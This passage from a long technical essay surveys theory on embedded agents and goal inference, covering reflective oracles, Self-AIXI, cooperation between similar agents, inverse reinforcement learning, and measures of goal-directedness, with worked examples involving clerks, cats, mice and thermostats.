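Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain, and then draws again. It therefore sometimes acts on a hypothesis under which an untried action is a good idea. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this with the same oracle, then in any computable environment the probability that each is playing almost the best reply to the others approaches 1. The agents don't need to know what game they are in, or even that other agents exist.

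In this theorem, "best possible" means only the best an agent could still do from its current position. A clerk who loses her job by experimenting counts as successful if she then does as well as she can without it. The agents also do not learn how the others would behave in situations that never arise.

Kalai and Lehrer were interested in ordinary Bayesian agents who know the game and see every move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) supplies a proof for this case, which the 2016 paper had not fully proved. Such agents eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care almost entirely about the current round, they end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

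This is surprising, because a Bayesian agent never has a reason to randomise, and game theorists had published several proofs that seemed to rule it out. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every randomised policy in the set, some deterministic policy in the set takes only actions to which the randomised one gives a reasonable probability. Wyeth and colleagues break this assumption with a diagonal argument. They list all the programs and define a policy that, at step *t*, uses the oracle to find out what the *t*-th program would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the set is on the list, so at some step each one takes an action that the new policy would never take there.

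In another proof, Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a tiny random amount to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so the players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of hypotheses excludes such payoffs, which can be arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can influence the players' estimates enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

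They are less comfortable assuming that everybody consults the same oracle, and they find it hard to see what could justify this. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the components of one mind. If so, parts of a single whole would be better able to predict one another than strangers are. An agent that only wants to model itself and its surroundings can use its own oracle, as long as the real environment is among its hypotheses.

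### Predicting one's own actions

In all these constructions, the agent's hypotheses still leave out its own policy. Its world can contain other agents of the same kind, but it chooses its own next action without ever predicting it.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is also uncertain about its own policy. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about how it behaves. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its model of itself predicts, and it plans no further ahead. Catt and colleagues argued that it comes to act as well as AIXI under certain conditions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's real policy is among its hypotheses about itself. They did not construct a set of hypotheses that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using a reflective oracle.

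Because Self-AIXI keeps its two sets of beliefs apart, it learns nothing about the world by observing its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Their agents have hypotheses about *universes*, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the agent's next action and *e* the percept that follows. The weight *w* of a universe λ then changes twice per step:

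$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}, \qquad w(\lambda \mid h a e) = w(\lambda \mid h a)\,\frac{\lambda(e \mid h a)}{\rho(e \mid h a)}$$

Here ρ is the average of all the universes' predictions. A universe gains weight each time it correctly predicts the agent's action or the world's response.

An agent of this kind can treat its own habits as evidence that it is part of something larger. Suppose the clerk notices that she puts forms about injuries in a separate pile, and she has no idea why. If a larger organisation had shaped her habits to suit its purposes, she thinks, she would do this with nine such forms in ten. Otherwise she would do it with about half of them. Ten out of ten forms favour the organisation by a factor of

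$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 357$$

which raises a prior of 1 per cent to about 78 per cent. Nothing has crossed her boundary to tell her this. Levin's node could in principle do the same, since training works by changing what the node does.

Meulemans and colleagues proved a version of the Blackwell and Dubins theorem for these agents. If the agent's prior has a grain of truth about the universe, including the agent itself, its predictions about its own actions and percepts approach the true probabilities. The agent must also give every action a positive probability at every point, which they call a grain of uncertainty. This requirement avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, but estimates for actions the agent never takes can still be unreliable, because the theorem covers only the history that occurs.

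The agent still needs a set of universes that includes worlds with agents like itself. Meulemans and colleagues show that one can adapt reflective oracles for this. They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, and prove that it exists. This predictor covers all computable universes and gives simpler ones more weight. The programs it makes predictions about can consult the predictor itself, so no separate oracle is necessary.

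### Cooperation between similar agents

If an agent's own actions are evidence about its universe, they can also be evidence about other agents in it. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs can be the same as in Critch's version, where each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

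Suppose the agent is not sure that its opponent is a copy. It gives this a probability *t*, and it thinks that any other opponent would cooperate with probability *c*. Suppose also that it considers itself equally likely to cooperate in either case, so that its own choice does not change *t*. Its expected scores are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2t + (1-t)\,2c \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } t + (1-t)(1 + 2c)$$

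The difference is 2*t* − 1 for any *c*, so the agent does better by cooperating if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

Critch's programs could also cooperate, but they had to read each other's source code, whereas these agents need only believe that they are similar. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses encourages this belief, because a universe with two copies of the same program takes less text to describe than one with two unrelated programs. They prove that under a universal prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of the world.

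The calculation depends on a disputed view of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would most like to learn it had taken, while causal decision theory considers only an action's effects. On the causal view, the agent should defect, because its choice does not affect the copy's and defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues follow causal decision theory, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, so they would defect against their own copies even though they include themselves in their hypotheses.

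Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and because it suits current AI models, which estimate how probable one thing is given another but cannot easily work out the effect of an intervention. Neither reason shows that it is the right theory for an agent that is part of a larger system. They observe that their agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. That seems sensible when the opponent is a copy. But suppose clerks tend to work slowly in firms that are about to fail, for reasons that have nothing to do with the clerks. An evidential clerk might hurry because working fast would be evidence that the firm is sound, even though it would do nothing to save the firm.

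The main result about groups also doesn't guarantee cooperation. If the agents have a grain of truth, they converge on what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs include predictions about what the others would do if the agent acted differently, and the agent may never have tested these predictions.

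### Good predictions from the wrong universe

A part can therefore hold the hypothesis "I am a component of such a whole" and revise it by Bayes' rule without contradiction. But the convergence theorems are about predictions, and different universes can lead to the same predictions. Suppose the clerk thinks it three times as likely that her firm wants profit as that it wants market share. If both kinds of firm would have trained her in the same way and would send the same forms in reply to anything she does, then λ(*a* | *h*) always has the same value in both universes, and so does λ(*e* | *h a*). Every update multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio stays at three to one even if she learns to predict every form correctly.

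The two firms might also differ only in how they would respond to an action she never takes. The theorems do not guarantee that she will try it.

These agents also need far more computation than a bounded part of the world could have. By stage 10 of the search for a reflective oracle, there are more than 10³⁰ ways to fill in the provisional answers, even though the search has covered only ten questions and run each program for only ten steps. An agent that averages over every computable universe is not smaller than its world in the way that Emmy is. Reflective oracles and the reflective universal inductor remove the obstacle that self-reference poses to a grain of truth, but they do so by ignoring limits on time and memory. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, and they name its need for unlimited computation as its one serious limitation.

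Emmy also has no fixed inputs and outputs, but a universe in this theory is still a sequence of actions and percepts, and the agent knows from the start which are which. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and modelled the agent as only some of the bits in the memory of the machine that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. They mention infra-Bayesian physicalism as a more radical departure from AIXI. Its hypotheses describe the world without specifying the agent's place in it.

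## When does a system's behaviour reveal its goal?

The clerk sees only the forms that come through her slots. An outside observer who could watch everything the firm does would find it much easier to infer the firm's goal. Most work on goal inference starts with an observer like this, who knows the system's whole policy and how its environment works, but even this observer cannot always identify the system's goal.

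Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. This total reward is the system's utility. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies the opposite problem, in which an observer assumes that the behaviour she sees is the best possible and tries to recover the reward function behind it.

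### One behaviour, many rewards

Suppose a cat lives in a house whose only rooms are a hall and a kitchen. Every minute it either stays where it is or crosses to the other room. The observer finds that the cat always goes to the kitchen and stays there.

Let the cat receive a reward of *r*_H for each minute in the hall and *r*_K for each minute in the kitchen, and let it value each minute at a fraction γ of the one before. Its policy is optimal if, in each room, its action leads to a room at least as valuable as the alternative. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the general form of this condition. Under the cat's policy, the values of the two rooms are

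$$V(\text{kitchen}) = \frac{r_K}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V(\text{hall}) = r_H + \frac{\gamma\, r_K}{1-\gamma}$$

and the difference between them is just *r*_K − *r*_H. The cat's behaviour therefore shows only that *r*_K is at least as large as *r*_H. Rewards of 0 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen fit, and so do 0.9 and 1. A constant reward of 7 in both rooms fits as well, because a cat that doesn't care where it is loses nothing by sitting in the kitchen.

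Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the hall gets 0 and the kitchen gets 1. This rule excludes constant rewards, but it is only a convention, because the cat's behaviour fits a reward of 0.9 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen equally well.

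Different rewards can lead to different behaviour once the house changes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the floor is now wet, so crossing it reduces the cat's reward by 2 units. A cat with rewards of 0 and 1 still crosses, because moving to the kitchen for good gains it 9 units. A cat with rewards of 0.9 and 1 would gain only 0.9, so it stays in the hall. An observer who sees the cat both before and after the change can therefore tell which of these two sets of rewards it has. If she could watch it behave optimally in every possible environment, she could work out its rewards up to harmless differences, such as adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number.

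The cat's mistakes can also help her if she knows how it makes them. If a cat's odds of choosing one option over another depend in a known way on the difference in value, a cat that chooses the kitchen 99 times in 100 wants it more than one that chooses it 6 times in 10. She can recover the reward function of such a cat, up to a constant, from its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments.

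### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Real systems make mistakes that the observer does not understand in advance. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what she can infer if she knows a system's entire policy but not how rational it is.

They describe the system as a pair. The reward function *R* represents what it wants, and the planner *p* is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, with all the system's biases and blind spots. A pair fits the observed policy π if

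$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows the system's policy π and has to work out both its planner *p* and its reward function *R*. The policy alone doesn't determine them, because any reward function fits π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Suppose an insurer makes money on most of its business but has always sold flood cover too cheaply. Most people would say that it wants profit and misjudges floods. Other pairs fit its behaviour equally well:

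| Planner | Reward | The insurer on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, but misjudges floods | Profit | Wants profit and makes one kind of mistake |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the insurer actually does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what it does, and never makes a mistake |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the insurer actually does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything it does, and always chooses the worst option |
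| Produces the insurer's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Does what the skilled planner would do for the opposite reward | Loss | Wants to lose money and gets nearly everything backwards |

Watching the insurer for longer would not help, because the observer already knows what it would do in every situation. The wet floor let her tell two cats apart because both were sure to act in their own interest, and she can no longer assume that.

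This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone trying to help the insurer achieve its goal. A helper's regret is the gap between the reward it achieves and the most it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that for every course of action, some reward function makes the regret at least half as large as it can ever be. Since every reward function fits the insurer's behaviour, the helper cannot rule out the one that makes its own regret this large.

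### Why simplicity does not choose the intended pair

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The hypothesis that the insurer hates everything it does looks very contrived, so one might expect this preference to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They measure the complexity *K* of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as the universal prior does. Any pair that fits is enough to produce the insurer's policy, by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the middle three pairs in the table. For some small constant *c*, then,

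$$K(\text{middle pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits, including the intended one. The middle pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Similarly, putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so the insurer that wants to lose money is about as simple as the one that wants profit.

They also conjecture that the intended pair is probably much more complex than the middle ones. The policy records what the insurer does, but the intended pair also has to record which of the insurer's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. People disagree about this, since judgements of rationality vary both between cultures and within them. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. They got conflicting answers, and some participants changed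 their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

The constant *c* usually gets too little attention. If the two minus signs add ten bits, they halve the weight ten times, and the universal prior favours the insurer that seeks profit by about a thousand to one. But the number of bits they add depends on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed pair would be shorter. There is no generally accepted way to choose the language. And if the intended pair needs fifty more bits than the policy does, the prior favours the insurer that has no goal by about 10¹⁵ to one.

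The argument is weaker for systems that plan well and have a simple goal. The shortest description of a perfect chess program's policy may be "make the moves that win". The planner that ignores all rewards can then be described as "make the moves that win, whatever the reward", which still contains the goal. An observer who found this description could predict what the program does in any position, and her only mistake would be to deny that winning is its goal.

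People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are sensible and which mistakes are forgivable, and that people cannot have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

### Assumptions about how planning fails

A common assumption is that people make mistakes at random, and that worse mistakes are rarer. Suppose the insurer has underpriced flood cover by mistake for twenty years, and the observer thinks a random mistake of this kind happens one year in ten. Twenty in a row would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so she will conclude that the insurer wants to lose money on floods. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that found the same problem with human biases. A bias keeps producing the same mistake, and an observer who expects random errors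 will interpret the repetition as a preference.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that planning fails because it takes a lot of computation. The modelled agent looks ahead until it has examined a limited number of possible situations, then carries out the most promising partial plan it has found. It plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random, so the agent sometimes looks far ahead and sometimes hardly at all.

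In one of their examples, an agent moves through a maze with locked doors, keys and coloured gems. It wants the blue gem, but it spends its first key on a door that only brings it closer, when it should have collected two other keys first. It can now never reach the gem. An observer who assumes perfect planning would conclude that it can't have wanted the blue gem, because no perfect planner with that goal would waste the key. Suppose instead she thinks that an agent after the blue gem would plan this badly 30 per cent of the time, and that one after the red gem would open this door only 2 per cent of the time. If she thought the two goals equally likely at first, then

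$$P(\text{blue} \mid \text{wasted key}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.02} \approx 0.94$$

The mistake is good evidence for the goal, because it is the mistake that a short-sighted agent with that goal would make.

The algorithm of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. Whenever the agent moves, the algorithm extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It drops guesses that do badly, and sometimes brings back a discarded goal that has become plausible again. It never has to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance, which saves a great deal of computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the method inferred goals more accurately than a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, including when the agent's plan failed.

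This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer has to know the rules of the maze, the list of possible goals and the general way in which the agent searches. She also assumes that the agent is searching for ways to reach its goal rather than miss it, which eliminates the reversed pair before she has seen any moves. That assumption is reasonable for people in mazes but harder to justify for an unfamiliar system, and an observer with a wrong model of how a system plans can become very confident of the wrong goal.

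### Agent or device?

All these methods assume that the system has a goal. But the evidence about the insurer was also consistent with its having no goal, and many systems, such as a stone rolling downhill, have none.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an observer may treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this is a good way to predict it. He called this the intentional stance. The definition of a goal used since the first section follows the same idea. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned it into a calculation. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Let *M*_d be the average probability that a large collection of devices gives to the observed behaviour, and *M*_g the average for a collection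 of agents. If the observer starts at fifty-fifty, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

One experiment calculated whether a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons was more likely to be a device or an agent. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 900 to one. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when the shortest route took 36, but the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one. The route was so hard to follow that even an inefficient path along it was strong evidence of a goal.

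Whether a system seems to be an agent depends on which kinds of agent the observer has considered. In one example, a triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. A device explained this path better than an agent with a fixed goal, but an agent that could occasionally change its goal explained it far better than a device.

The answer also depends on which devices the observer has considered. If every computable rule counts as a device, one of them is "work out the best route to the blue balloon and follow it". The observer can therefore redescribe any agent as a device by adding a planning program of fixed length, so there is a limit to how strong the evidence for an agent can become. Orseau and colleagues suggest using a prior that penalises slow programs, which makes such redescriptions less probable.

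The calculation needs only a record of inputs and outputs and a model of the environment, so an observer can apply it without touching the system. But such a record cannot show whether a system produces a result by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and so does what an agent would do if it wanted to stop the water. They add that the method is of little use when a system makes only one simple choice, because a rule such as "go left" is already as short as any description in terms of goals.

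### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe does not, because it would not grow to fit if the pipe were wider.

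Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting the cheese if it tries to go right is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

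against 0.3 if it tries to go left. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If it starts going left, its choice depends on what the choice leads to. She can also leave the cheese alone and change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. A mouse that wants the cheese should then set off to the left in order to end up on the right.

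These experiments can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Both the ice and the cheese affect the mouse's choice, so it might care about position for its own sake. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary of the same work, describes a test for this. The experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

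An ordinary thermostat is not an agent on its own under this definition, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if somebody had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. The same goes for most programs trained by reinforcement learning. After training, they usually keep the same policy whatever effects their actions have, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a world where those effects were different. On this account, the goal of recognising cats belongs to Levin's network together with the process that trains it, so a node trying to find the goal might have to look beyond the network.

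Of the three approaches compared here, this one requires the most from the observer. She has to change how the world responds to the system, let the system learn of the change, and wait until it has adapted. She also has to decide beforehand which quantities to measure, and which of them describe events, like the mouse's position, and which describe the rules behind events, like the iciness of the floor. An agent embedded in a larger system can seldom carry out such an experiment on that system.

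### Scoring goal-directedness

Kenton's definition gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure. It is based on how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

To do this she needs to know what pursuing a utility function would look like at every level of skill. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it contains no further assumptions. When there is only one decision, this policy chooses action *d* in situation *s* with a probability proportional to

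$$e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d,\, s]}$$

where the number β represents skill. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy almost always takes the best action. The score is the accuracy of the best prediction over all values of β, minus the accuracy of a random guess, with accuracy measured by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the system does.

For example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives this a probability of 80 per cent, so the score is

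$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. We can tell from the score that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants it, which is the same problem as with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. But this assumes that systems try to succeed.

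When the observer has no goal in mind, she can try a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. They enlarged the target area from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the target, so its behaviour looked like the skilful pursuit of those squares alone, which is a narrower goal than the real one.

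They also proved a theorem about means and ends. Suppose an insurer's decisions can affect next year's profit only through this year's sales. The insurer will then score at least as high for some goal about sales as for any goal about profit. An observer can therefore find evidence of a plan without waiting for its distant results. But for the same reason, the score cannot show that profit was the final aim. An experiment like Kenton's could show this if the insurer lost interest in sales after learning that somebody had cut the connection between sales and profit.

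Computing the score requires less interference than Kenton's test, but a record of the system's behaviour is not enough. The observer must also run other policies in the same environment, or simulate them with a model, to find out what other levels of skill would look like. The result depends heavily on what she measures. If she counts the system's own actions among the things it might want, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because its goal could always be to do exactly what it does. If she leaves out what the system really cares about, the score may be close to zero.

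The three approaches treat an ordinary thermostat very differently. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions. Kenton and colleagues don't consider it an agent unless the analysis includes its designers. MacDermott's measure gives a thermostat the highest possible score for controlling the temperature if it always makes the uniquely best choice.

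### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that each one records how well a system fits the observer's model rather than a property of the system.

In one of their less damaging examples, they take the cheese away from MacDermott's mouse and point out that random wandering is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other, since every policy scores zero and zero is the highest score available. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a world without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants any.

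Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, or it may want to keep the cheese from other mice. It may want to eat now or store the cheese for later. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by replacing the cheese with bread or adding a second mouse. However, she can always describe a more specific goal that would lead to different behaviour only in a situation she has not tried. This is the cat's problem again, and as with Moore's black boxes, some rival always fits the test results. A prior that favours simpler goals can still make one answer much more probable than the rest.

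Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these models usually contain a single agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Known methods for solving such games take time that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which limits the size of the systems anyone can analyse. However, Kenton and colleagues correctly identify two agents with different goals in one of their small examples.

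Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that systems can pursue the same goal with very different internal arrangements, so a goal leaves no standard trace. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the networks only sorted points into two groups, and other researchers who look for goals inside networks read their activity while they run, not the raw connection strengths. A goal may also be partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be looking for cheese without having anything inside it that represents cheese.

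Another recent method, which Everitt and colleagues applied to large language models in 2025, separates ability from effort. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, it first measures what a system can do in controlled conditions, then compares the system's behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. This avoids concluding that a system lacks a goal when it only lacks the ability to achieve it. The experimenter still has to choose the task, so the method shows whether a system is pursuing that task, but not what other goals it might have.

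Rajcic and Søgaard's critique is closer to Dennett's own view than its title suggests. jbkjr (2021) explains in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* that, for Dennett, whether something is an agent depends on the observer, but how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour for a given observer is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if their users state their assumptions. They would rather watch how systems behave together in realistic simulations than look for a goal inside each one.

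In the comments under jbkjr's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different worry. Even if a goal perfectly predicts everything a system has done so far, that alone is no reason to expect it to predict what the system will do in new kinds of circumstances. He thought the observer would need something more, such as knowledge of how the system works inside. jbkjr replied that the observer could require a description that also predicts behaviour in new situations, but agreed that finding one takes further assumptions about the system. For example, an observer who has seen the insurer only in good years may be sure that its goal is to pay every valid claim, and still not know what it would do in a year when paying them all would ruin it.

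## What can a part infer about the whole's goals from the signals it receives?

Even an observer who could see everything the insurer did would need assumptions to infer its goals, and the clerk sees far less. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, sets an upper limit on how much she can learn from what she sees.

Let *G* be the whole's goal, *X* the full record of signals that have crossed the part's boundary in either direction, and *B* the conclusion that the part draws. The mutual information *I*(*G*; *X*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *G*. If the goal can affect the part's conclusion only through the signals, the data-processing inequality holds:

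$$I(G;B) \le I(G;X)$$

No analysis can give a part more information about the whole's goal than the signals it has received contain. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely goals takes ten bits of information, so a part that receives one yes-or-no signal a day needs at least ten days, however fast it thinks.

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, describe a boundary of this kind, known as a Markov blanket. The outside world acts on a system's sensory states, which affect its interior, and the interior acts on the world through separate active states. But a part can also get information from its origins, bypassing this boundary. If engineers chose a node's first connections with cats in mind, those connections carry information about the goal before any signal arrives. So *X* has to include whatever built or altered the part.

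If two goals would produce the same signals whatever policy the part followed, the signals cannot change the odds between them. This is why the clerk could not tell a firm that wanted profit from one that wanted market share. With a faster computer, she might work out what each goal predicts or decide that one was implausible to begin with, but the signals still would not favor either goal.

### What the node in the cat network could learn

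Levin guessed that the node in his cat network could never understand the network's goal. A calculation with invented numbers shows when it could at least tell one goal from another. Suppose the node thinks it equally likely that the engineers want the network to find cats and that they want it to find faces of any kind. These are its chances of a reward when it fires:

| The node fires on | If the goal is "find cats" | If the goal is "find faces" |
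|---|---|---|
| a cat's eye | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a human eye | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Cat eyes teach it nothing about which goal is right. Each reward multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so after a million cats the node is still at fifty-fifty. Human eyes are far more informative. If the node fires on three of them and receives three rewards, the odds in favour of faces are

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^3 = 729$$

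to 1, or a probability of about 99.9 per cent. A missing reward would divide the odds by nine.

What the node can learn about the goal depends on which pictures the engineers show and how much of each picture reaches it. If they train the network only on cats, the node can never test whether firing on a human eye brings a reward. Suppose instead that half the eyes are human, but the node can't distinguish them from cat eyes and fires on both. It should then expect a reward half the time if the goal is cats and nine times in ten if the goal is faces. The average information per picture falls from about 0.27 bits to about 0.15, and the node needs twelve rewards in a row, instead of three, to reach odds of 729 to 1. It also has to know what share of the eyes are human to work out how often it would be rewarded if the goal were cats.

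The odds of 729 to 1 compare only two goals. A third goal, "find mammals", would also reward the node for both kinds of eye, and the node has no evidence against that goal until it fires on something like a horse. The node also has no evidence about why the engineers want the network, since the rewards could be the same whether it is for a cat flap or a film archive.

Rewards are a convenient means of control partly because they carry so little information. Levin told Musing Mind that people trained animals for thousands of years before they knew what brains were. A circus trainer needs to know only a little about what a rat likes to teach it to put a ball through a hoop, and the rat can learn the trick without knowing that the circus exists.

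A whole might also have a goal without rewarding its parts. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated two agents looking for food along a line by sensing a chemical. The pair performed better when the agents could infer each other's beliefs and align their goals, especially when what suited each agent also suited the pair. No trainer rewarded the agents for the pair's success, although the modellers built in the ability to align goals. A part of such a system could therefore find no sign of a trainer in its record even though the whole had a goal.

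### Disturb something and see what pushes back

The part can also look for a goal by interfering with its surroundings. William Powers, who developed a theory of behaviour as the control of perception, devised a test for this. The tester picks a quantity the system might be controlling, disturbs it, and compares the resulting change with the change expected if nothing opposed the disturbance.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, gives the mathematics. Let *L* be the loop gain, which measures how strongly a deviation acts back on itself through the system's response. It is negative when the response opposes the deviation. Then

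$$\text{actual change} = \frac{\text{change without opposition}}{1 - L}$$

Suppose the clerk opens her window on a cold day. She calculates that this should cool the room by 6.2 degrees, but the temperature falls by only 0.2. The loop gain is therefore −30, meaning that something supplies enough heat to warm the room by 30 degrees for each degree it is too cold. The 0.2-degree drop brings 6 degrees' worth of heating. If the temperature had fallen by the full 6.2 degrees, she would have had no evidence that anything was controlling it.

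Powers found loop gains of at least this strength in people. His subjects moved a handle to keep a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer pushed the bar at random, and they typically cancelled about 97 per cent of the disturbance. In another experiment, the handle affected four bars at once, each with its own disturbance, and the subject chose one to hold still without saying which. Powers could identify the chosen bar because it moved much less than expected from the effects of the handle and the disturbances.

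A part that looked for simple correlations could easily miss the controlled quantity. The subjects could detect a disturbance only by watching the bar, yet the correlation between the bar's position and the handle's movements was normally below 0.1. The correlation between the handle and the invisible disturbance was normally above 0.99. When control works well, the controlled quantity barely changes, so it looks unrelated to what the controller does.

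The test can reveal what a system is controlling without revealing how the system works. Powers changed the way the handle affected the bar, so that the same movement had a larger effect near the edges of the screen than at the centre. The subjects' responses followed the inverse of the new rule so closely that their response curve reflected the properties of the apparatus rather than their own. A part in the experimenter's position would learn little about the mechanism that opposes it, but it could still find the value that the mechanism maintains. So a part may be able to find a goal even where the theorems show that it cannot work out another component's full rule.

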